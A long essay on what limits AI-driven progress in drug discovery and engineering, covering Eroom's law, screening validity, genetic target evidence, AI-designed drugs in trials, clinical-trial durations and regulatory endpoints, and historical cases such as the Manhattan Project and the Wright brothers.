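Worse choices of drug can't directly explain most of the decline in approvals per dollar, which Eroom's law implies was about 32-fold between 1965 and 2010. *Six decades of evidence*, a review of published failure rates, puts them between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s, so the success rate has fallen by roughly half at worst, from 20% to 9%. Most of the decline therefore came from spending more on each candidate, partly on larger and longer trials. This doesn't solve the puzzle about the tools, because if screening and sequencing had worked as people hoped, the success rate should have risen several times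 over instead of falling.

The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and that number has roughly doubled, according to Scannell in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The FDA's drug centre approved 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* counts 53 launched in the United States in 2025. Scannell considers the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each has fewer potential patients.

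Costs are still rising, but more slowly than before. The accounting firm Deloitte estimates that large companies' average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. At the old rate, it would have more than tripled even after inflation. The companies' return on research reached 7.0% in 2025, but only 2.9% excluding GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity.

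### Why more screening didn't help

Scannell and Bosley treat drug discovery as a ranking problem. Researchers score many candidates with a test that stands in for patients, such as a cell culture or a sick mouse, and develop the highest scorers. The test's predictive validity is how closely its ranking matches how the candidates would rank in patients. Scannell and Bosley express it as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means the test is no better than picking at random.

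A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations above the average candidate. Then:

average quality of the top-ranked candidate = predictive validity × average top score

The top score rises slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 100 candidates scores 2.5 on average, the best of 1,000 scores 3.2 and the best of 10,000 scores 3.9. Screening 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the top score by only about a fifth. Increasing predictive validity from 0.5 to 0.6 also raises the result by a fifth, without any extra screening.

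Now suppose that only the best 1% of all candidates would work in patients. The chance that the top-ranked one is among them is roughly:

| Candidates screened | Predictive validity | Average quality of the top-ranked candidate | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.94 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.54 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 1.32 | 15% |

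A company that starts in the top row can get from 21% to 32% by screening ten times as many candidates or by using a slightly better test. But more screening may not make up for a worse test. In the bottom row, the company screens a hundred times as many candidates as in the top row and still does worse, because a poor test mostly selects compounds that happen to be good at passing it.

Scannell and Bosley find the same pattern with several tests in a row. In one of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good enough, and each test would pass the top tenth. Researchers screen 14 candidates for each good one they find with a single test of validity 0.9, 33 with two tests of validity 0.7, and 70 with three of validity 0.6. A second test can make the final choice worse if its results agree closely with the first test's and only weakly with results in patients. Mass screening helps a lot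 when the test is good and good candidates are rare, so better tests and more screening work best together.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests got worse while biology advanced because the industry used up its best ones. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked well in people. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so a new drug for the same condition would make little profit. Companies therefore moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancer, where the models are poor. A poor model can stay in use for decades because it never leads to the cure that would make it unnecessary.

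This may also explain the recovery since 2010. Many rare diseases and some cancers have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can build a model with the same fault and pick out the patients who share it.

The account is plausible, but Scannell and Bosley offer it as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the predictive validity of the industry's tests over the decades. There is better evidence that particular animal models are weak now. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed 83 drug therapies from studies of acute injuries in small rodents. Only three led to a new kind of drug approved for the injury studied. The count rises to 41 with therapies that had serious caveats, regional approvals and approvals for other conditions included, so the strict figure understates how useful the animals were.

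A critic named Groenen disputes that animal models are the root cause of failure, and argues that the failure rate may be an economic equilibrium. If companies had better tests, they might attempt harder diseases until about as many drugs failed as before. *Six decades of evidence* replies that biological factors account for about 77% of the failures with a reported reason. That doesn't rule out Groenen's explanation, because drugs for harder diseases would also fail for biological reasons. A flat success rate is therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems.

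### Evidence from human genes

Researchers can use genetics to test a drug target in people before anyone makes the drug. Some people inherit a variant that weakens a particular protein, much as a drug might, and their health shows what a lifetime of weak treatment would do. For example, the protein PCSK9 slows the removal of LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that Black Americans with an inactive copy of its gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without one. The FDA approved two drugs that block PCSK9 in 2015.

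PCSK9 is an unusually good case, but the pattern is general. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. If 6% of unsupported mechanisms succeeded, about 16% of supported ones would. The advantage grows with confidence about which gene is responsible, but hardly depends on how strongly the variant affects people. This makes sense because a drug can block a protein far more completely than a common variant does.

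*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that most of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers matched past drugs with genetic findings, many of which came after the companies had chosen their targets. A company that chose targets this way in advance may not do as well. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether known genetic links predicted later successes, and found that they did for Mendelian traits, which a single gene largely determines.

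Choosing better targets accounts for the entire factor of 2.6, which is more than most improvements in chemistry could achieve. Many past failures were therefore avoidable in principle, as someone who expects a lot from better judgement would predict.

### A shortage of ideas or of good tests?

Critics who doubt that more intelligence would bring more progress can cite Eroom's law. Scannell says it is relatively easy to propose new treatments for diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's. Chemists could make an almost unlimited number of compounds, and many proteins have never been targeted with a drug. An AI system that produced another million hypotheses of the usual quality would therefore add little. As DeBardeleben's warning suggests, those hypotheses could even all fail together if researchers ranked them using the same misleading mouse model.

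But the law is equally hard to reconcile with the view that more experiments are all we need. Screening a compound is an experiment, and companies screened vastly more compounds without getting more drugs for their money. They lacked experiments that could predict how drugs would work in patients. Finding a better test, or working out why an old one misleads, depends partly on insight.

It also takes data. By the usual statistical formula, a researcher would need about 200 drugs with known effects in patients to tell with reasonable confidence whether a new animal model has a predictive validity of 0.5 or 0.6. Few diseases have nearly that many, and a disease with no effective drugs has only failures to compare. A cleverer researcher could reason about whether the model has the right biology, but couldn't confirm the answer without that data. For PCSK9, somebody had to think of looking for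 people with unusually low cholesterol, but the researchers also needed DNA and years of medical records from thousands of volunteers.

Companies also have little financial incentive to build better disease models. They can patent a molecule, but once an early trial shows that its mechanism works, competitors can pursue that mechanism without having paid for the model. Scannell points out that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on laboratory models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often sense which models are poor but use them anyway because they are cheap, quick or fashionable.

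The drug record is therefore good evidence for the middle claim, that other inputs limit the gain from more thinking. It is much weaker evidence for the strong claim, because choosing targets and tests is cognitive work, and doing it slightly better has large effects.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has sped up some of the early work. The British company Exscientia said it took less than a year to find DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with the usual more than four years. In January 2020 DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but its developers had dropped it by 2022.

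*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) made the first systematic count. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase I, and 21 had succeeded. About 40% succeeded in Phase II, close to the historical average, but only around ten had reached that phase.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual interpretation, that Phase I mostly tests the molecule and Phase II mostly tests the target. AI has learned to design well-behaved molecules, but the biology is as uncertain as ever. This fits Oettl's point about perfect molecules and wrong targets. The Phase I figure needs some caution, though, because Citeline's records show that pass rates depend on how strict a company chooses to be. A small company with one or two drugs has strong reasons to continue testing them.

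A newer comparison partly addresses this problem by matching companies by size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, substantially better than similar companies without AI, and about the same success rate as those companies in Phase II. If AI companies had merely been pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of those drugs should have failed in Phase II, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the sample is small, and industry-wide success rates have not changed.

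If the Phase I success rate in Citeline's data rose from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, 10.6% of programmes would end in approval instead of 6.7%. Each approval would need nine or ten programmes in Phase I instead of 15, but it would still need seven in Phase II and two in Phase III. Doubling the Phase II success rate would do more, because it would double the number of approvals and halve the number of Phase II programmes needed for each one.

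AI has not produced a visible surge in new candidates either. Citeline (2026) counted 22,940 drugs in development worldwide at the start of 2026, 3.9% fewer than a year earlier and the first fall since the mid-1990s. Most of the drop came from tidying the records of drugs that had not reached human trials. The number of drugs in each phase of human trials rose, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*.

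### Two drugs in late trials

The results for individual drugs are mixed. BenevolentAI used its software to choose the target for BEN-2293, an eczema treatment that failed to show a benefit in a Phase II trial in 2023. Schrödinger, an American maker of drug-design software, stopped work on its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, lists both failures and quotes a concession in a 2025 paper on the drug rentosertib that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others and that none had yet got through Phase III.

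Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has since done so. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger's software, which combines physical simulation with machine learning, and then sold it to the Japanese company Takeda. The Phase III trials involved nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Another Phase III trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib, the trial's principal investigator reports in Stein Gold (2026), *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. The FDA should decide on approval by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

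This is a large benefit to patients from a better molecule, so it would be a mistake to dismiss molecular design as easy. Stein Gold attributes the difference to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long the effect lasts. But the result is little evidence of whether AI can find new targets, because TYK2 was already a low-risk target. Deucravacitinib had shown that blocking TYK2 works, and people who inherit a weakened version of the protein are less likely to get psoriasis. Skin diseases also have one of the highest success rates in Citeline's data, at 17%.

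Rentosertib is a better test of that, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Respiratory drugs have the lowest success rate in Citeline's data. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on placebo. This is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But each group had only about 18 patients, the trial was mainly about safety, and the margins of error for the two averages overlapped.

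Insilico said in 2021 that it had gone from choosing the target to a finished candidate in about 18 months. Human trials began around the end of that year, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that the first Phase III patient had received the drug. Discovery was very quick, but testing in people has already taken more than three times as long and has not finished.

The delay also limits what we can infer from these results about today's AI. Companies chose the targets and designed the molecules several years ago, in some cases before AlphaFold's predictions were available, using systems much weaker than those of 2026. Current systems may be far better at choosing targets, but Phase II success rates won't reflect that until these systems' candidates have been through the same trials.

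## What makes clinical trials slow, and how far can they be shortened?

Human trials account for most of a drug's development time, and they have recently become longer. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), written by an executive at the research company IQVIA, reports that a drug's path through trials took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. An AI system that finds a candidate drug in one year instead of five would save four years but still leave about ten years of trials.

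Amodei discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", and Patel asked him to suppose that they take a year. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) attributes the one-year figure to Amodei. In the published transcript, Patel suggests it, although Amodei had used a figure of about a year per drug in his 2024 essay.

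Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success and a trial's speed are separate variables. Even if a company is almost certain that its drug works, it still has to recruit a thousand patients, ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug to act.

Amodei had argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it helps. His argument is about the size of a drug's effect, which is not one of Teslo's two variables.

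### Where the time goes

The most detailed breakdown comes from Getz, Smith and Kravet (2022), in *Protocol Design and Performance Benchmarks by Phase*, who collected dates from 187 trials that ended before the pandemic. These are the average numbers of days:

| Stage | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, from final plan to first patient | 125 | 130 | 166 |
| Recruitment, from first patient to last | 309 | 439 | 508 |
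| Treatment and follow-up after the last patient joins | 172 | 316 | 462 |
| Checking and closing the data | 58 | 65 | 57 |
| Writing the report | 170 | 169 | 148 |

After the trials, a regulator reviews the drug, which normally takes the FDA 10 to 12 months. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies*, reviews became nearly two months shorter between 2014 and 2018 while trials became nearly seven months longer, so reviews have not been what is slowing drugs down.

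Recruitment is the longest stage in Phases II and III. The average Phase III trial enrolled 589 patients at 82 sites in 14 countries, so each site enrolled about seven patients, or one every ten weeks. Recruitment has since slowed further, from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. Some of the slowdown comes from a change in the mix of trials. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials recruited faster than before but made up a larger share of the total. It also found that the gaps between consecutive trials, which the table doesn't include, had grown by three months.

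The length of a trial depends heavily on the disease. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phase III trials lasted an average of 58.6 months for cancer drugs and 14.8 months for vaccines.

Costs vary even more. Thomas Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated that the main trials behind new drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 cost a median of $19 million each, or about $41,000 per patient, and that the most expensive cost nearly $350 million. Some of this spending achieves little, since 23% of the procedures that patients underwent in the Phase III trials that Getz and colleagues studied had nothing to do with the main outcomes.

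### Stronger drugs need smaller trials

Many large trials count events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and compare how fast they occur in two groups. The hazard ratio is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group, so 0.8 means that the drug prevents about a fifth of the events. With equal groups, the number of events a trial needs is roughly:

required events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln hazard ratio)² = 31.4 / (ln hazard ratio)²

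The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 2,000 patients all start on the same day and that untreated patients have events at a rate of 10% a year:

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Time until they occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 630 | 4.2 years |
| 0.6 | 120 | 9 months |
| 0.4 | 37 | 3 months |

Amodei is right that much better drugs need much less testing. If one drug prevents three times as many events as another, its trial needs to record only about a seventeenth as many events to show that it works.

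Teslo is also right to focus on effect size. A trial of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 needs 630 events whether the company is 10% or 90% sure of success. If AI picks the right target more often but the drugs are no stronger than today's, more trials will succeed, but each will take as long as before. Amodei's remark about weak drugs therefore supports a one-year trial, at least partly, but Patel's remark about failed drugs doesn't.

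The first patient took imatinib, a leukaemia drug, in June 1998. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients with the chronic form of the disease who took an adequate dose. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001, after a review of less than three months. Testing and approval still took almost three years, which is very fast for a cancer drug.

The advantage shrinks once a good treatment exists. Suppose that, compared with no treatment, the first strong drug for a disease has a hazard ratio of 0.3 and a rival would have 0.2. Doctors can't ethically leave patients with a serious disease untreated, so they test the rival against the first drug. The hazard ratio between the two drugs is 0.67, so the trial needs 191 events, and events are now rare because both drugs work. A trial with the same 2,000 patients would take four years to reach that number. A very successful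 AI would face this problem repeatedly, because each good drug makes the next one harder to test.

### Waiting for outcomes and side effects

The formula assumes that a drug starts working at once, but many drugs take time to work, and some outcomes are slow to appear. Teslo gives ageing as the extreme case, since researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show that a drug extends life.

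A reader who commented on her essay at Asimov Press objected that if every patient with a chronic disease is healthy a few months after taking a drug, nobody needs a fifteen-year study to see that it works. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the drug is safe. If a drug raises the risk of stroke by 30%, a trial needs about 460 strokes to detect the increase, by the same formula, however well the drug treats the disease. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib reduced fractures in a trial of more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned it because a later analysis found more strokes among those who took it.

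Regulators accept much less evidence than that, but they do set a minimum. The ICH E1 guideline, which drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed in 1994, covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. It asks for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in total, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. The numbers follow from a simple rule. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, then with 95% confidence:

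highest plausible risk = 3 / n

If 100 people take a drug for a year and none has a serious side effect, the trial rules out a yearly risk above 3%. With 1,500 people, it rules out a risk above 0.2%. Ruling out a harm that affects one person in 100,000 would take 300,000 people, so doctors find such harms only after approval.

Most drugs for chronic conditions therefore cannot go from first patient to approval in one year unless regulators change this guideline. The required exposure alone takes a year, and a company also has to find a safe dose, recruit the hundred people and get the results reviewed. Even with a perfect drug and no other delays, the practical minimum looks like about two years. Drugs for deadly diseases can go faster because patients and regulators accept more uncertainty.

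### Osteoporosis: a good animal model and few new drugs

Osteoporosis suggests that drug development faces serious obstacles besides predicting which drugs work. Researchers can remove a rat's ovaries to produce bone loss that closely resembles the human disease after menopause. Results in these rats predict results in women so well that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against 57.8% for all diseases, by Teslo's figures. The disease affects more than 10 million Americans, yet Teslo counts only two drug candidates in late-stage development.

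She blames the endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures. Companies had to show that a drug prevents fractures, and fractures are rare even in women at high risk. *Proxy Praxis*, a series by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts a typical Phase III trial at 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, costing $500 million or more. The formula gives a similar size. If 1% of untreated women break a hip each year and a drug prevents 30% of those fractures, a three-year trial needs about 9,700 women. If the drug prevented 60%, the trial would need about 1,800.

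Dennis Black, who helped lead the effort to change the endpoint, told AuntMinnie that it had become "just not feasible" for companies to develop new therapies (*FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*). Trial costs may not be the only obstacle. Older osteoporosis drugs are cheap and work fairly well, so a new one has to improve on them, which Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Fewer than 15% of people who have had a fracture get any osteoporosis drug, and romosozumab, approved in 2019, reached few patients because of its price, the need for injections and a warning about heart risks.

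A surrogate endpoint is an earlier marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For fractures the obvious candidate is bone mineral density, which doctors have measured since the 1980s. In 2013 a group of academics set out to show that changes in density predict changes in fracture risk. They needed no new experiments, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured both. It still took 12 years:

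- Until 2018 they located and pooled data on more than 150,000 patients from 50 trials, which many companies held under different legal terms. Some data sets had changed owners several times.
- They sent their first application to the FDA in 2018. The agency accepted their full plan in 2022, promised a decision by January 2025 and gave it that December.

The whole project had about $2 million, less than half a percent of the cost of one fracture trial. Companies had little reason to pay more, because any competitor could use the new endpoint for free.

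The Institute for Progress estimates that a trial based on bone density would need 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. The 18-month estimate looks optimistic, because the FDA (2025) accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months as the measure. Using bone density greatly reduces the number of patients and the cost, but the wait for results is still two years, compared with two to five years otherwise.

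There is also reason to be cautious about surrogates. In the 1990s a trial found that fluoride made bones denser without preventing fractures, because it changed the bone's chemistry and left it brittle. In cancer, Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad (2015) examined 36 drug approvals from 2008 to 2012 that rested on surrogates such as tumour shrinkage. Several years later, researchers had shown that five of the drugs lengthened life and 18 didn't, while the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown.

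### Long trials steer research

Trial length also affects companies' choice of which drugs to develop. Companies usually apply for a patent before human trials begin, so every extra year of testing leaves them one year less to sell the drug without competition. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied this effect in cancer research in 2015. Regulators accept surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, because a blood test can show whether treatment is working, but in only about half of approvals for solid tumours. Private investment was 112% higher in blood cancers than in solid tumours. According to Teslo's account of the study, getting a drug to market one year sooner raises research spending on it by 7 to 23%.

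Blood cancers also differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as how easily researchers can take samples, so shorter trials may not account for the whole 112%, though they plausibly account for some of it. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost a total of about 890,000 years of life because of underinvestment in treatments that are slow to test.

Teslo's best argument is that if AI makes discovery cheap for all diseases and trials stay as they are, companies will put most of the new drug candidates into diseases whose trials reach their endpoints quickly. Ageing, early-stage cancer and the prevention of chronic disease would gain least, although many of the benefits Amodei forecasts are in those areas.

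She also argues that slow trials hold back the AI systems that design drugs. These systems learn mostly from cells and animals, and they need data from people to do much better. Those data come from small early trials, so the systems can improve only as fast as the trials run. The same Asimov Press reader answered that an AI as capable as the best researchers would need no more data than they do. But more than nine in ten of those researchers' candidates fail, so an AI that only matched them would still be unable to reliably predict trial results. To do so, it would have to learn more from the same data or find a better substitute for patients.

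### How fast trials can go

The pandemic showed how quickly vaccines can be tested when governments treat speed as urgent. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. Large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised both in December. Designing the Moderna vaccine took days and testing it took nine months, which fits the critics' argument that testing is the bottleneck. But those nine months were less than a tenth of the usual time, which fits Amodei's argument that trials can be much faster.

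Several things made this possible. The vaccines were so effective that 162 of the 170 infections that decided the Pfizer–BioNTech trial were in the placebo group. The virus was widespread, so infections accumulated quickly among the trial's more than 43,000 volunteers. Governments spent billions of dollars, which let companies overlap the trial phases and manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. By mid-November Pfizer had recorded more than enough infections to show that its vaccine worked, and it applied for authorisation only once half the volunteers had also completed the two months of safety follow-up that the FDA required.

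Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Volunteers received their second dose after three or four weeks, and protection took another week or two to develop, so that schedule would have left only a few weeks to count infections. Regulators could have met it by allowing the large trial to start immediately or by accepting antibody levels in place of infection counts. Either choice would have meant less safety evidence before millions of healthy people took the vaccine.

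RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, is better evidence about organisation, because its best-known drug, the steroid dexamethasone, had only a moderate effect. The organisers enrolled their first patient nine days after drafting the plan. They kept the paperwork short, collected little data and counted deaths within 28 days. By 16 June 2020, less than 100 days after the trial started, they could report that dexamethasone reduced deaths from 25.7% to 22.9%. In under 12 weeks, 176 hospitals enrolled more than 11,000 patients. That is over five per hospital per week, compared with one every ten weeks at the sites in Getz and colleagues' data.

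RECOVERY shows that a trial of a drug with a modest effect can be very fast without any unusual insight into biology. The pandemic supplied unusual numbers of patients with the same disease, and doctors already knew the side effects of dexamethasone. A trial of a new drug for a rare cancer would have neither advantage, but much of RECOVERY's method should carry over to conditions that hospitals see every day, such as heart attacks and strokes.

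Some countries have quicker rules in ordinary times. In Australia, researchers can start most early trials once a hospital ethics committee approves them, and only have to notify the national regulator. Teslo reports that sites there begin dosing patients about twice as fast as US sites, though her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry. American law already gives the FDA only 30 days to object to a first human trial, so most of the time saved probably comes from preparing a simpler application.

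In China, doctors can test some experimental treatments in small hospital trials before a company applies to the national regulator. RSM's *Life sciences industry outlook* cites a report that companies there go from early discovery to a trial application in 50 to 70% less time than elsewhere, and recruit patients two to five times faster than in the United States. It attributes the faster recruitment to large, concentrated groups of patients and well-equipped trial sites.

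The FDA has also begun to change. In 2025 it began offering selected companies vouchers for a review in one or two months instead of 10 to 12, though even the fastest review saves less than a year of a ten-year development process. In early 2026 its leaders said that one convincing large trial would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. Companies often run the two trials side by side, so this will probably save more money than time. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) describes another FDA plan, to monitor trial data in real time, which could shorten the wait between phases.

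### Which delays could intelligence remove?

The delays have four kinds of cause, and more intelligence would help with some much more than others:

| Cause | Examples | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Bone density changes slowly, and some side effects take years | Find earlier markers, or drugs that act sooner |
| Statistical | Researchers wait for enough events | Design stronger drugs, and pick patients at higher risk |
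| Organisational | Contracts, recruitment, scattered data, gaps between trials | Do much of the work, if hospitals and companies cooperate |
| Legal | Reviews, minimum safety exposure, approval of endpoints | Prepare better evidence, but governments decide |

Selecting higher-risk patients is an underrated way to shorten trials. If an AI system could identify people whose risk of the outcome being measured is 20% a year instead of 10%, those outcomes would occur about twice as fast. But the results would apply most clearly to people at high risk, and doctors might hesitate to prescribe the drug to others.

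The organisational delay in the bone density project was partly due to a shortage of cognitive labour. Black said that more staff to find and process data would have sped it up, and an AI system could do much of that work. But it couldn't make a company's lawyers release the data, or make the FDA decide in January instead of December. Amodei does not expect intelligence alone to solve this. He told Patel that he worries AI will discover drugs faster than the approval process can handle them, and he wants to reform that process, which puts him close to Teslo on policy.

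By Getz and colleagues' averages, the three phases and their reports take about 9.5 years, excluding the gaps between trials and the final review. Start-up, closing the data and writing reports account for about three of those years. If AI eliminated the time spent on these tasks, the trials would take roughly 6.6 years, making them 1.45 times as fast. This is a generous assumption, because start-up includes waiting for ethics committees and hospital lawyers. Also recruiting patients five times as fast, the top of the range reported for China, would cut the total to roughly 3.8 years. Stronger drugs and overlapping phases could reduce it further, towards the two-year minimum for chronic conditions.

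Amodei's forecast for biology allows for "a few tries" at each problem. Suppose a disease takes three attempts, each depending on what researchers learned from the last, and the first two drugs fail at the end of Phase II. At the pace of the trials that Getz and colleagues studied, this would take about 20 years. If AI did all the paperwork and nothing else changed, it would take nearly 14, too slow for his forecast of a century's progress in five to ten years. If recruitment were also faster, it would take under eight.

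## What sets the pace in engineering?

Engineers don't have to wait for patients to get better, so a new machine ought to be quicker to test than a new drug. But they do have to build things, and building can cost far more than design. Critics like to cite the atomic bomb. Mukunda credits his figures for its budget to Wellerstein, and Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives the full breakdown:

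| Site or activity | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mostly enriching uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (making plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium and other raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (designing the bombs) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

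Wellerstein concludes that the Manhattan Project was arguably more about industrial production than research. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran Los Alamos, made a similar point when he told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". He also deplored the tendency he shared with his colleagues to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands, which is close to the charge behind the name "nerd's fallacy".

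A 4% share of the cost can understate an input's importance. Economists sometimes use cost shares to measure importance, on the assumption that a firm buys more of each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount to output. In that case, 10% more of an input with a 4% share raises output by about 0.4%. But the Manhattan Project couldn't buy physicists this way, because no salary would have produced a second Niels Bohr.

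It is more useful to ask which part of the project held up the others. By May 1945 the uranium bomb was ready except for its uranium, which Oak Ridge didn't finish making until July, so more bomb designers would not have helped. The plutonium bomb did depend on the designers. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early in the simple design they had planned. They had to invent another, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Without it, the $390 million spent on the plutonium factory at Hanford would have produced nothing usable.

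The new design could also have produced more bombs from the same uranium. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein says that after the first test Oppenheimer suggested remaking the uranium bomb as several bombs of the new type. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he wanted the bomb delivered as fast as possible.

Better knowledge would also have saved money. The government paid for both uranium and plutonium because nobody knew which would work, and for heavy water in case graphite failed in the reactors. A planner who knew that plutonium would work could have skipped most of Oak Ridge and saved more than half the budget, but would still have had to build Hanford.

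Wellerstein thinks Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it never reached the industrial stage, and much less because of what its physicists misunderstood. But a government will only build factories on the scale a bomb requires if somebody persuades it that they will work. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed about a kilogram of uranium-235, when others had assumed it would take tonnes of uranium. Their figure was much too low, but it helped convince first the British government and then the American one.

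### Two hundred wings

Mukunda's other example is the race to fly. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights, who made bicycles, tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and flew in December 1903.

Langley also tested his designs, so testing alone doesn't explain the Wrights' success. In 1896 one of his steam-powered models flew more than half a mile. Nobody was on board, so the flight couldn't show whether a pilot could control a full-sized version. The Wrights treated control as the main unsolved problem, and they knew from bicycles that a rider can keep an unstable machine upright by constantly correcting it.

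The Wright brothers' wind tunnel also began with a suspicion that published data were wrong. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated from those data, so they decided to measure lift themselves. They spent nearly a month getting air to flow evenly through a wooden box. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the Wrights tested about 200 shapes mainly to check and perfect the tunnel. They then chose about 30 of the best designs and changed one feature at a time. Much of the error came from a figure for air pressure that engineers had used since the eighteenth century and that was about 50% too high.

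The tunnel also saved a great deal of time. The brothers had been building and flying one glider a year, but the tunnel let them compare 200 wings in about two months. They still needed test flights, and Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* counts nearly a thousand with the new wings in 1902. They could not have worked out a wing's lift by thought alone, because nobody at the time could calculate it. But they beat Langley largely by choosing better tests and inventing a faster one, so their success is poor evidence that intelligence matters little.

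### Engines, reactor fuel and a rocket

Modern machines need far more testing. Isegoria's *Why it's so hard to build a jet engine* (2025) reproduces much of an essay by Brian Potter of the newsletter Construction Physics. In the 1970s Rolls-Royce spent $874 million on its RB211 engine, close to $7 billion in today's money, and the project bankrupted the company. Pratt & Whitney spent about $10 billion on its geared turbofan. *Building the future of flight* (2020), from its parent company Raytheon Technologies, gives the same figure.

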